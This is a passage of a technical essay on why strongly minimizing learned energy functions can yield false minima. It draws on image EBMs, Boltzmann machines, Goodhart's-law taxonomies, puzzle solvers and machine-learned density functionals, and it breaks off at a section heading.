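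Unrolled descent runs a fixed number of descent steps, measures how far the final answer is from the right one, and backpropagates the error through all of those steps to adjust the network. It doesn't compare the energies of good and bad answers. *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (Amos and Yarats, 2020) tested this on a small problem where the right answer to an input x between 0 and 2π is x·sin x. The search started at y = 0 and took 10 steps with a step size of 0.1. The trained network gave good answers after 10 steps, but its energy had no minimum at those answers, and further steps quickly moved away from them.

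It is easy to see why this can happen, because the following energy would solve the task perfectly:

E(x, y) = −(x·sin x)·y

The energy's slope in y is constant, so each step adds 0.1·x·sin x to the answer. The answer is exactly right after 10 steps and twice the correct value after 20. It never stops changing because the energy has no minimum, yet the training loss is zero.

Amos and Yarats also trained an energy with a search that draws 100 candidates at each iteration and concentrates on the best 10. The training loss was the same, but the learned energy had minima near the right answers. They caution that this method can overfit to its own settings in less obvious ways. They also suggest randomizing the number of descent steps or using several starting points, and some recent reasoning models use similar techniques.

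### Long runs on image energies

Short sampling runs that start from noise are the best-studied case. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks as energies, then sampled from them for much longer than during training. They compared two training methods on flower photographs.

| | Short-run recipe | Convergent recipe |
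|---|---|---|
| Steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Start of each run | Fresh noise | End of an earlier run |
| Noise during the run | None | Matched to the step size |
| Optimizer | Adam | Plain stochastic gradient descent |
| Long runs afterward | Oversaturated images | Realistic images |

The first model produced realistic and varied images after 100 steps from noise. Long runs that started from real photographs drifted on this model to oversaturated images with much lower energy than the photographs, but stayed realistic on the second model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, since the recipes differ in several other ways.

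The extra steps alone would not have helped. Nijkamp and colleagues found that with little or no noise, the network adjusts the steepness of its energy to the length of the run, so that the average movement per step times the number of steps is close to the distance between a noise image and a real one. If that distance is 50 units, a network trained with 100 steps learns to move images by about 0.5 units a step, and one trained with 200 steps by about 0.25. The paths are nearly straight in both cases. The run never reaches the stage of wandering among the model's low-energy images, so those images never become negative samples.

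The usual warning signs are also missing. During training, the average energy of the negative samples stays close to that of the data, because the network can balance the two by changing how far the sampling runs travel. The final samples also look good. In experiments with two-dimensional data, where one can plot the entire learned distribution, short-run samples reproduced the true distribution even though the model's own distribution was sharply concentrated and wrong.

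Older models had the same defect. Nijkamp and colleagues examined energies that other groups, including Du and Mordatch, had trained with various networks and starting points. When they sampled for much longer than in training, they always got unrealistic images with lower energy.

The companion paper *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) calls the short run "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and concludes from this that one should keep the sampler and discard the energy. The energy then only has to point the run in the right direction for a fixed number of steps. This is a reasonable way to generate images, but it does not require the energy to be lowest at a good answer.

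### The same peak in Boltzmann machines

Convolutional networks are hard to analyze, and one might blame the effect on something peculiar to them. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found it in a much simpler model. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of binary units for the data, v, and one layer of hidden binary units, h, with connections only between the layers. Its energy is

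E(v, h) = −Σ v_i w_ia h_a − Σ b_i v_i − Σ c_a h_a

where w, b and c are the trained parameters. Decelle and colleagues trained such machines on nine datasets, including handwritten digits, faces and human genomes. Each training run started from random states and lasted between 10 and 10,000 steps, depending on the machine. They then generated new samples from random states for up to 100,000 steps and measured the quality along the way, for example by comparing correlations between pixels with those in the data.

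For the machines trained longest, sample quality peaked when the number of sampling steps equaled the number used in training. A machine trained with 10 steps produced good digits in the right proportions after 10 steps, but too many 1s after much longer runs. At the peak, generated samples were about as probable under the model as the real data. With more steps, they became more probable than the data while their quality fell.

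Whether quality peaks depends on the mixing time, the number of steps a sampler needs before its state is no longer affected by where it started. If the sampling runs used in training are longer than the mixing time, quality improves smoothly and then stays constant. But the mixing time grows during training, so a number of steps that is enough early on may be too small later. With 10 steps per update, the peak appeared after roughly 1,000 updates, and even with 10,000 steps it appeared after about 100,000.

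Decelle and colleagues also tested the other common methods with 10 steps per update. The machine trained by contrastive divergence gave real digits a high likelihood but could not produce any digits from a random start. The one trained with persistent chains produced digits, but only after a very long run. We would expect both results, given the regions these methods cover.

### Why the match holds only at the training length

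Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, proved why the peak lies where it does. Let k be the number of sampling steps per update. Training with short runs uses the gradient

(average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over samples after k steps)

If training reaches a point where this is zero, the two averages are equal. Their Theorem 3.1 follows almost immediately: the trained model reproduces the data's averages of ∂E/∂θ if we sample it with the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps k as in training. Sampling for a different number of steps adds an error term, which can be large for long runs if k was much shorter than the mixing time and vanishes if k was much longer.

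The theorem covers only these averages, or moments. In a Boltzmann machine, the moments are the averages of the units and of products of pairs of units, so the theorem guarantees that the correlations match. In a convolutional network, the moments have no simple meaning, and matching them does not guarantee realistic images. Agoritsas and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on small photographs, using a network trained with 150 steps per update. The images were best at 150 steps and got worse after that.

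They also solved a case exactly. Let y be a single number and E(y) = J·y²/2, where J is the only parameter. If the data have variance 1, the right value is J = 1. Langevin sampling for a time t (the step size multiplied by the number of steps, for very small steps) from a starting distribution with mean 0 and variance v₀ gives samples with variance

v₀·e^(−2Jt) + (1 − e^(−2Jt))/J

Training sets J so that this equals 1 at the end of the training runs. Solving for J gives the values below.

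| Starting variance v₀ | Length of training runs | Learned J | Variance at that length | Variance after a very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −2.51 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 0.1 | 7.48 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the samples start at a single point and have to spread out quickly. Noise alone would spread them too slowly, so training turns the energy upside down to push them outward, which leaves it with no minimum. The variance matches the data's exactly at time 0.25, but it grows to 4.5 at time 0.5 and 60 at time 1. Agoritsas and colleagues prove that J is negative whenever the training runs are shorter than half the difference between the data's variance and the starting variance.

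The second and third rows are more like the image experiments, where broad noise has to shrink to a narrow set of images in a short time. Training makes the energy too steep, so sampling for longer concentrates the samples too much.

### Persistent chains can also fall behind

Theorem 3.1 is about runs that restart each time, so one might hope that persistent chains solve the problem. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, analyzed a model in which it is possible to calculate how the energy and a persistent chain change together. A candidate y is a list of N numbers whose squares sum to N, and the energy is

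E(y) = −½ yᵀWy

where W is a symmetric matrix of trained weights. The lowest-energy candidates lie along W's top eigenvector, the direction in which yᵀWy is largest. If training gets this direction wrong, the minimum is in the wrong place.

The outcome of training depends mainly on the sampling rate, the amount of sampling per unit of training time. At a high enough rate, training ends close to the correct solution and stopping early has no benefit. At lower rates, the top eigenvalue, which determines how deep the minimum is, rises above its correct value and then slowly relaxes. Meanwhile, the top eigenvector lines up with the main direction of the data and then turns partly away from it. The model gets better and then worse, so stopping early helps.

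Below a critical rate, the chain never settles along the data's main direction, and the finished model stays biased however long training lasts. The calculations use non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but they agree with simulations. Tulinski and colleagues also trained larger Boltzmann machines on protein sequences and saw the same rise above the correct value, followed by poor alignment with the data. Persistence thus reduces the steps each update needs, but the chain still has to keep up with the changing energy.

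### Could the oversaturated images be atypical minima?

The saturated images, like the grey image among pure noise, might come from a correct energy. Du and Mordatch attributed theirs to "low temperature modes", meaning regions of very high probability that a sampler finds when it has too little noise, so the fault would lie with the sampler.

Whether this is plausible depends on the noise. With a step size η and noise of standard deviation s, Langevin sampling with small steps draws from exp(−E/T), where the temperature is

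T = s²/(2η)

The standard formula sets s² = 2η, which gives a temperature of T = 1. With η = 0.01 and s = 0.01, the temperature is 0.005. For the pure-noise images, sampling at that temperature would return almost uniform grey images with an energy of about 8 instead of 1,536. Du and Mordatch's published algorithm sets the noise separately from the step size, so their explanation may well be right for their runs.

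Sampling at the wrong temperature can't explain the long runs on the flower photographs. Nijkamp and colleagues trained the short-run model without noise, but for these long runs they used Langevin sampling with a Metropolis–Hastings correction, which accepts or rejects each move so that the temperature stays at 1 for any step size. The runs started from real photographs. If the learned energy had been correct, the photographs would already have been fair samples from the model, and correct sampling would have kept them fair samples at every step. Their energies would have stayed within the range of the data, but they fell far below it. This argument doesn't require the runs to have settled, so slow mixing can't explain the drop either.

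The Boltzmann machines provide a second check because their sampler has no step size or noise level to get wrong. It redraws each unit from its exact probability given the others. Long sampling runs still produced samples more probable than the data, but this did not happen when the sampling runs used in training were long enough.

The temperature explanation could still hold if the learned energy is a correct energy multiplied by a large number. Sampling it at temperature 1 would then be the same as sampling the correct energy at a low temperature, and its lowest point would not move. The second row of the Gaussian table is an example, where the learned energy is 7.48 times the correct one, so sampling at T = 7.48 would give the correct distribution.

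But short-run training doesn't usually multiply the whole energy by a single number. If the data in the Gaussian example also vary in a second direction, with variance 0.01, and the starting variance is still 4 and the run length still 0.1, the samples have time to settle in that direction and training finds the correct steepness of 100. A temperature of 7.48 would then correct the first direction but make the variance in the second 7.48 times too large. The spherical model is an even clearer case. Changing the temperature rescales W without turning its eigenvectors, so if the top eigenvector points away from the data, the minimum is wrong at every temperature.

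We therefore think the oversaturated images are false minima, or at least regions to which training gave far too much probability. We are less sure how much of the error is in the overall scale of the energy and how much is in the ranking of images. We could test this by sampling the flower model at a range of higher temperatures. If no temperature gave realistic long runs, the ranking would have to be wrong.

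### Training that repairs the long runs

Better negative samples fix the problem, as expected if poor coverage causes it. Nijkamp and colleagues' convergent recipe keeps 10,000 persistent images and runs 100 of them for another 500 sampling steps at each update. The noise added at each step must be large enough that the network's gradient cannot dominate it. A standard deviation of about 0.015 worked for images of 32 by 32 pixels with values from −1 to 1. Starting every run from fresh noise can give the same result, but it takes about 20,000 steps per update, 40 times as many.

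Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, extended the repair to CIFAR-10, a more varied set of small photographs. They used persistent chains with properly scaled noise throughout, and only 100 steps per update. For the first 50,000 updates they trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's changes. In this phase, short runs came to produce realistic images, but long runs produced very unrealistic ones. They then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate for another 100,000 updates. The short-run images hardly changed, while the long-run images gradually came to resemble them.

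This is better evidence than the comparison of the two flower models, because only the optimizer and the additional training differed, while the network, data, noise and number of steps stayed the same. Hill and colleagues could not get realistic long runs with Adam alone. Nijkamp and colleagues found that a high learning rate spoils convergent training even with plain gradient descent. Based on the spherical model, this may be because the chains can keep up with a slowly changing energy in the same number of sampling steps. The number of steps per update is therefore a poor measure of coverage by itself.

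Hill and colleagues' result is also evidence against the atypical explanation, since better training doesn't remove an atypical minimum. However, the better training repaired sampling at temperature 1. A search that minimizes the repaired energy without noise could still end at an image as atypical as the grey square.

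## The extremal Goodhart explanation, premise by premise

Long sampling runs on image energies seem to go wrong because they reach images whose energy was never raised in training. The extremal Goodhart explanation applies the same idea to minimization in general. A simple mathematical model shows how strong search could make a good proxy fail. Whether this happens in a given system depends on four claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

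### Garrabrant's disc

The model comes from *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Each candidate has a proxy value U and a goal value V. For a learned energy, U would be −E. Across candidates, U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, restricted to the disc U² + V² ≤ r².

Let the correlation be 0.8 and the radius 4, with both values having mean 0 and variance 1 before the cut. Only about 0.3% of the normal distribution lies outside the disc, so the boundary is hard to notice among ordinary candidates. The average goal value V for these candidates is very close to 0.8U. But the highest possible V at a given U is √(16 − U²), which shrinks as U grows. The line V = 0.8U leaves the disc at U = 3.12 and V = 2.50. At U = 4, V can only be 0.

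Best-of-N selection by the proxy gives these averages:

| Number of draws, N | Proxy U of the winner | Goal V of the winner | Goal V if there were no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.85 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.04 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 1.91 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 1.45 | 3.89 |

Extra draws help up to about 1,000 and hurt after that. The goal peaks a little before U reaches 3.12 because the boundary has removed some of the best candidates by then. As N grows without limit, the winner approaches the point U = 4, V = 0.

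The last column shows the effect of regressional Goodhart alone in this example. The winner's goal value is always lower than its proxy value but keeps rising, so more search is never harmful. Garrabrant uses this contrast to separate the two effects, because only the extremal effect disappears when the boundary is removed.

In the disc, even unlimited search does no worse than a random draw, since both give an average goal value of 0. In other shapes, search can do much worse.

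### Model insufficiency and change in regime

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In one, model insufficiency, someone has learned an approximate relation between proxy and goal that is accurate only in the region they observed. One of their examples is a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small. Suppose the goal is V = s − 0.01s³, and every observation has s between −1 and 1. The cubic term is at most 0.01 in magnitude, so U = s looks like an excellent proxy. Raising s improves the goal up to about s = 5.8, where V is 3.85. At s = 10 the goal is back to 0, and at s = 15 it is about −19.

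In a change in regime, the relation itself is different at extreme values of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as V = U + x up to some threshold a and V = U + y above it. Their examples include wind speed, which depends on height differently in the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it.

A learned energy fits model insufficiency better. The rules of Sudoku are the same for every grid, so a network that had learned them exactly would be right even about grids unlike any in its training data. The fit is imperfect because Manheim and Garrabrant also count an instrument that is systematically wrong in one region as a change in regime, and an energy outside the region its training samples cover is rather like that. More negative samples could fix the energy under either description. But if the problem is model insufficiency, a better network might also extrapolate correctly from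 the existing samples.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* classifies Goodhart failures by what the optimizer got wrong. It treats extremal Goodhart as a functional error, a mistake about how one quantity depends on another. It also separates relations that were wrong when learned from relations that were right and later went out of date. A false minimum is the first kind of error, because it exists as soon as training ends and nothing about the problem changes during the search. Developers could therefore find it before release, provided they search as hard as any user will.

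### The argument

For a learned energy, the extremal explanation comes down to four premises:

1. In the covered region, low energy goes with right answers.
2. Outside the covered region, training did not fix this relation.
3. Stronger minimization reaches candidates outside the covered region.
4. Some of the candidates it reaches there have lower energy than the right answer.

If all four premises hold, minimization improves the answers at first and makes them worse later. If the first fails, the energy was never a good proxy. If the third or fourth fails, the energy may be badly wrong somewhere, but the search never returns a point from there.

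### Does low energy go with right answers?

Puzzle solvers provide the best evidence that it can. Chen and colleagues tested their solver on 422,786 very hard Sudoku puzzles. A single descent solved 99.4% of them, and keeping the lowest-energy result of five descents solved 99.9%, which is close to the most that any way of choosing among the five could have solved. Choosing the run with the lowest energy also gave the right answer more often than choosing the run that had converged most completely.

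*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* reports a case that looks like extremal Goodhart but probably isn't. The task was to find values for five true-or-false variables that satisfy a logical formula. An encoder network turned the formula into a vector, a search changed this vector to lower a learned energy, and a decoder turned the result into an answer. Decoding the encoder's vector directly gave about 95% satisfaction, but decoding after the search gave about 56%, even though the energy had fallen steadily. The search had moved the vector into regions the decoder wasn't trained on, and runs for different formulas all drifted towards the same place.

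This fits the last three premises quite well, but the first one fails. The correlation between energy and satisfaction was weak at every step of the search, including the early ones. The energy had been trained to be lower for the original vectors than for copies with random noise added, and that training didn't involve the answers. The decoder also contributed to the low score, since it had been trained only on the encoder's vectors. So the score doesn't show that a good proxy failed under optimization. The paper's results are also hard to reconcile with each other, because satisfaction falls during the search in one analysis but stays constant while the energy falls in another.

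### What training leaves open

The second premise is the least controversial. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that, in machine learning generally, a finite training sample specifies the learning objective on only a subset of the possible inputs. Developers of energy-based solvers have reached the same conclusion in practice. *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization* (2025) trains an energy's gradient at noisy versions of right answers. This does not guarantee that a right answer has the lowest energy, so the method adds a loss that compares right and wrong answers, partly to shape the energy in regions that the noisy versions miss.

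Other ways of producing negative samples leave gaps too. In noise contrastive estimation, the network learns to tell training data from samples of a fixed noise distribution. Dai and Du warn that if the noise is easy to recognize, the network can succeed without learning much about the data. An image model trained against random static, for instance, would learn little about the many bad pictures that don't look like static. Another option is to train a second network to generate low-energy candidates. This is fast, but the second network tends to miss some of the low-energy regions that need correcting.

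In a small enough space, the second premise is false. Dai and Du describe a method for training robots that draws its negative samples uniformly from all possible actions. Suppose an action consists of two numbers and we divide the range of each into 100 parts, which makes 10,000 cells. A million updates with 256 negative samples each would put about 25,600 samples in each cell, so nothing would remain uncovered. If an action consisted of ten numbers, there would be 10²⁰ cells, and almost all of them would stay empty.

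Even in an empty cell, the network may have extrapolated correctly. The second premise says only that training gives no guarantee.

### Does stronger search leave the covered region?

This depends on how well the training covers the points that the search reaches. Chen and colleagues trained their energy on its own descent paths. During training, they randomly varied the number of steps and the step size, started later stretches of descent where earlier ones had ended, and kept the search on the surface of a sphere so that it stayed bounded. A longer search therefore mostly visits points similar to those seen in training. The solver had only four rounds of refinement in training, but its accuracy kept improving with more rounds at test time, by smaller and smaller amounts.

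They also added a term to the loss that rewarded the search when it settled on a right answer and penalized it when it settled on a wrong one. Without this term, the accuracy of a single descent fell from 99.0% to 45.3%. In the finished solver, runs that ended in a wrong answer usually still had large gradients, so most of them had not settled.

These results count against the claim that strong minimization always leads to false minima. But they agree with the extremal explanation, which predicts them only when the search goes beyond what training covered. By contrast, the long runs on image energies searched far beyond anything in training.

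The number of steps is therefore a poor sign of danger. Manheim argues in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that a long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient, and suggests looking for extreme proxy values or extreme inputs instead.

A search can leave the region covered by training data without being especially strong. Dai and Du recommend adding energies to combine requirements, and note that each energy must then be accurate wherever the sum is low, which may be a region with few training examples for any of them. Suppose the correct energies are E₁ = y²/2 and E₂ = (y − 8)²/2, and one network learns E₁ from examples between −2 and 2 while another learns E₂ from examples between 6 and 10. The sum of the correct energies is lowest at y = 4, which is outside both ranges, so the two networks could have any values there.

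### Is anything out there lower than the right answer?

A counting argument makes the fourth premise look almost certain. We can divide the uncovered candidates into regions and assume that each region's energy is an independent draw from a normal distribution whose mean is well above the energy of the right answer. If the mean is 4 standard deviations above it, each region has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of having lower energy than the right answer. Among 32,000 such regions, we should expect about one to do so.

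| Average gap, in standard deviations | Regions needed to expect one below the right answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 |
| 4 | 32,000 |
| 6 | 1 billion |
| 8 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 14 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ |

Spaces of answers are easily large enough. A Sudoku with 50 empty cells has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible fillings. If each counted as a region, several thousand would have lower energy than the right answer even with a gap of 14 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution is cautious, because far fewer regions would be enough if the errors were heavy-tailed.

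The weak point is independence, because a network computes all its energies from the same parameters. Suppose 90% of the variance in the 4-standard-deviation case is a shift that affects all regions of a given network equally. The expected number of regions below the right answer is still one, but most networks have none and a few have hundreds. The chance that a network has at least one among 32,000 drops from 63% to about 0.2%. Smoothness also reduces the number of regions, because neighbouring fillings of a grid may have nearly the same energy error.

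However, a participant in *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart?*, an online discussion that Garrabrant opened, observes that a learned model's errors are probably larger for inputs unlike its training data. If the standard deviation in those regions is twice as large as we assumed, the gap shrinks from 4 standard deviations to 2, and 44 regions are enough. So we can't conclude much from the count unless we know how a network's errors are distributed, and nobody seems to have measured that for a large energy model.

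There is direct evidence for images. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) trained an energy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave photographs of house numbers lower energy than its own training data. New CIFAR-10 images had about the same energies as the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. But low energy alone does not prove an error, because house-number photographs tend to be smoother, and even a correct energy can be very low for smooth images that almost never occur. For example, if the data were Gaussian noise centred on grey, a uniform grey image would have the lowest energy but would almost never appear.

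*Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (2022) strengthens the case for error. It attributes the high probabilities that energy-based models give to unfamiliar inputs to short sampling runs that explore too little and to a wrong ratio of noise to step size. Changing the sampling during training fixed the problem on simple artificial data, as we'd expect if poor coverage is the cause.

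The third and fourth premises also have to hold for the same candidates. A low-energy region does no harm if the search never reaches it. One reply in the discussion that Garrabrant opened compares local search to water running downhill in the United States. Far more water ends up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. Gradient descent similarly favours minima with a large area draining into them, so a deep but narrow false minimum could go unnoticed for a long time.

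That limits what we can learn about this premise from Chen and colleagues' results, because five descents on a puzzle would almost certainly miss a false minimum that only one descent in a million reaches.

### What "extreme" has to mean

The word "extremal" can refer to an extreme score, a great distance from the data, or a lack of constraint from training. These often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

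The grey image among pure noise has an extreme score but is only an atypical minimum, so an extreme score isn't enough. Distance from the data is no better a criterion. If random static supplies the negative samples for a model of photographs, training raises the energy of static at every update, even though static is far from any photograph. An image very close to a photograph may still differ from it in a way that training never tested, as adversarial examples suggest.

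The argument depends on training having left the energy unconstrained for some answers. The energy matters only because it guides a search, and it doesn't have to be extreme, since a perfect search will choose a wrong answer whose energy is just below that of the right one. Distance from the training samples is at most a rough guide to where constraint is missing. It is useful because comparing a candidate with those samples is easier than comparing it with the network's entire training history.

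This is narrower than Garrabrant's definition, but we prefer it for learned energies because it identifies a remedy, which is better negative samples.

### Constructing a candidate or selecting one

Causal Goodhart is the remaining candidate explanation. Gradient descent constructs its answer, while best-of-N only selects one from a generator's finished candidates. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart replaces the intervention with sampling. If the problem disappears when we pick cases that already have a high proxy value, it was causal.

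Selection and gradient descent can reach the same energy but give answers of different quality. In this example, each candidate has a feature a, which makes it a good answer, and a feature b, which doesn't matter. In every ordinary candidate a and b are equal, so the learned energy E = −(a + 3b) ranks all ordinary candidates perfectly. A selected candidate with an energy of −8 has a = b = 2. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 raises b three times as fast as a, so it reaches the same energy at a = 0.8 and b = 2.4, a much worse answer.

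A worse energy, E = −(3b − a), also ranks ordinary candidates perfectly. Selecting an ordinary candidate with an energy of −8 gives a = b = 4, but descent reaches that energy at a = −0.8. No test on ordinary candidates could distinguish these energies from a good one.

A small experiment in the discussion of gradient descent and Goodhart found the same effect in neural networks. The experimenters trained one network as the goal and a second, the proxy, to imitate it from only 50 random points. They drew a million random points, then optimized the same points with 50 gradient steps on the proxy. At equal proxy values, the optimized points had lower goal values than the random ones. When they trained the proxy to match the goal's gradient instead of its value, the optimized points did better than the random ones.

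As a check, they also chose the best of 100 random points, and this made no difference at equal proxy values. It cannot make a difference, because best-of-N selects only by score. Among its winners with a given score, the mix of good and bad candidates is the same as among the generator's ordinary outputs with that score. If selection by energy picks bad candidates, the generator must already produce bad candidates with very low energy, however rarely. Descent, however, can produce candidates that the generator never would.

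We don't think causal Goodhart competes with the extremal explanation for learned energies. In the example with a and b, descent leaves the line a = b, where all the training data lie, and arrives at combinations whose energies were never tested in training. Negative samples with a = 0.8 and b = 2.4 would have exposed the bad weights. Causal Goodhart describes how descent leaves the region covered by training, and extremal Goodhart describes what it finds outside. Equal scores therefore don't imply equal safety, because descent can leave the covered region at a score that selection reaches safely.

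Manheim would probably accept part of this. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski separates systems that search a space of candidates for high scores from systems such as thermostats, which act without searching. Manheim places gradient descent between the two, because it must move through the space step by step, but counts it as selection in almost all practical uses. A search over Sudoku grids, for example, changes neither the puzzle nor the energy, and we can discard any grid it produces.

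Manheim also stresses that causal Goodhart can occur without extremes. If the aim is to fill a cup, pouring until the water spills is an extremal failure. Breaking the cup by moving it against a wall to catch more water is a causal failure, and it can happen while the cup is half empty. By analogy, a single gradient step can damage an answer if the energy's slope is wrong at the starting point. Such early damage would be a reason to train the slope, not evidence that the search had gone too far.

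### Observations that would decide the matter

Any test has to measure coverage without using the energy's errors. If we call a region uncovered because the energy is wrong there, nothing could count against the explanation. One could save the negative samples during training and later compute how strongly updates at those samples affect the energy of the suspected false minimum. If the effect is close to zero for all of them, training barely changed that energy.

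With such a measure, the most direct test is to compare candidates of equal energy inside and outside the covered region. If the extremal explanation is right, those outside should be wrong more often. If the errors come from noise of the same size everywhere, location should make no difference. The test should treat candidates from descent and from a generator separately, because descent uses the energy to construct candidates, while a generator produces candidates that the energy is then used to select from.

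Developers could also test the explanation by increasing coverage, either by adding the false minima they have found as negative samples or by running the sampler for longer in training. Further minimization should then start to hurt only at a higher optimization pressure. Extra training data without new negative samples should help much less. Neither change should help with an atypical minimum.

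An easier check is to retrain the network from different random parameters. Where training doesn't determine the energy, the energy depends partly on the starting parameters, so the false minima should differ from one network to the next. If many networks share a false minimum, its cause is probably something they have in common, such as the data, the training method or the architecture. The low energy of house-number photographs may be an example, because the same error occurs in most deep likelihood models, according to the 2019 study.

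The explanation fails for a system if low energy isn't correlated with right answers even in the region that training covered, or if wrong answers always have higher energy than the right one. It also fails if false minima persist in regions that training sampled thoroughly. In that case the network may be too small to fit all the answers, as in an overloaded Hopfield network. More negative samples would then raise the energy of some wrong answers only by making the energies of other candidates less accurate.

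## Strong minimization where the right answer can be checked

Physics and puzzles both offer problems whose right answers we can compute independently. In physics, a very accurate learned energy can become badly wrong after a few steps of minimization, but recent puzzle solvers keep improving when they minimize for much longer than in training.

### Learned density functionals

Density functional theory is a method for calculating the energy of electrons in molecules and solids. It describes the electrons by their density n(x), roughly how many there are near each point x. For particles that do not interact, the total energy in a potential v is

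E[n] = T[n] + ∫ n(x) v(x) dx

where T is the kinetic energy. The density that minimizes E is that of the ground state, the state with the lowest energy. For most systems nobody has a practical exact formula for T, so researchers have tried to learn one from examples.

The variational principle provides a test for false minima in these energies, because no density can have a lower total energy than the ground state. If a learned energy is accurate at the true density but the search finds a much lower value elsewhere, that minimum is false.

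Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, studied up to four particles in a one-dimensional box. Each potential had three dips of random depth, width and position. They stored a density as its values at 500 points, and their model predicted T by comparing a new density with the training densities:

T(n) = Σ_j α_j exp(−‖n − n_j‖² / 2σ²)

where training sets the weights α_j. With 100 training densities for one particle, the mean error on new ground-state densities was 0.15 kcal/mol, for kinetic energies averaging 3,390. Chemists usually count an error below 1 kcal/mol as accurate.

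The same model's slope was useless for minimization. It oscillated wildly around the true slope, and more training densities did not help. *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (Li, Snyder and colleagues, 2014) explains why. Nine numbers determine each potential, so the training densities lie on a surface with at most nine dimensions in a 500-dimensional space. The data show how T changes along this surface but not how it changes in the other 491 or more directions. The model's slope is wrong in each of these, and the errors add up. In their example, descent from a training density produced large errors within the first few steps, so the failures began close to the data but in directions the data did not cover.

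Snyder and colleagues fixed the search without changing the energy. At each step, they found the five directions in which the 30 nearest training densities varied most, and kept only the part of the gradient along those directions. The search then worked, although it still made the errors larger.

| Particles | Mean error on exact densities (kcal/mol) | Mean error after restricted minimization | Largest error after minimization |
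|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 6 |

The errors grew by a factor of 7 to 20, but they can also grow this much when the energy isn't learned. A standard approximation derived by hand has a mean error of 217 kcal/mol on the one-particle densities and 1,903 kcal/mol after minimization, about nine times as much. Searches from different starting densities gave slightly different results, and the result with the lowest energy was not the most accurate.

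Li and colleagues then varied the number of directions in which the search could move. The table shows their results with the 10 nearest training densities at each step.

| Directions allowed | Error with 40 training densities (kcal/mol) | Error with 100 training densities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 1.6 |

Allowing the search a fifth direction raised the error almost 2,000-fold with 40 training densities, and only 18% of the searches converged, but it did no harm with 100. This is very direct evidence for the extremal explanation, because the learned energy was the same within each column and only the region open to the search changed. The training energies were also practically exact, so noisy data can't be the cause.

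Snyder and colleagues also had a way of measuring coverage without looking at the errors. Their formula for the model's uncertainty at a density n is

V(n) = k(n, n) − k(n)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(n)

Here k(n, n) is the similarity of n to itself, k(n) lists its similarities to the training densities, K contains the similarities among those densities, and λ is a small constant. None of these terms contains the true energy of n. On 5,000 densities from a wider range of potentials, the error clearly rose with V. But these were true ground-state densities, whereas unrestricted descent produces unphysical ones.

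### A less accurate network that survives minimization

The same problem occurs with neural networks and far more data. Costa, Scriva and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization*, trained theirs on about 120,000 densities of a single atom in a random light pattern. They warn of local traps and of false minima, which arise when an inaccurate slope leads to an unphysical density whose predicted energy is below that of the true ground state.

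Standard convolutional networks predicted the energies of exact densities almost perfectly, leaving 0.004% to 0.009% of the variance unexplained. But descent on them was unstable unless it was stopped early, and stopping early made the answers less accurate. Costa and colleagues therefore added layers that average the network's parallel channels. The new networks left 0.03% to 0.04% of the variance unexplained, several times as much, but descent on them stayed stable however long it ran. More channels made the results more accurate.

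Accuracy on right answers is therefore a poor guide to how far an energy can be minimized before the results get worse. The result also complicates the extremal explanation, because Costa and colleagues used neither negative samples nor data on slopes. The training data covered the same region, but the network extrapolated better outside it. Averaging may have helped because the channels' errors partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging 260 channels would make the overall error about 16 times smaller. The two kinds of network also differed in depth and in how they pooled their inputs, so averaging may not explain the whole improvement.

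*1D Kinetic Energy Density Functionals learned with Symbolic Regression* (2024) notes that machine-learned functionals require either special minimization strategies or training on slopes as well as energies. Its method instead searches for an explicit formula built from the density and its derivatives. Such a formula has an exact slope everywhere, and its restricted form leaves less room for arbitrary behavior between the data points.

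### Crystal structures and new designs

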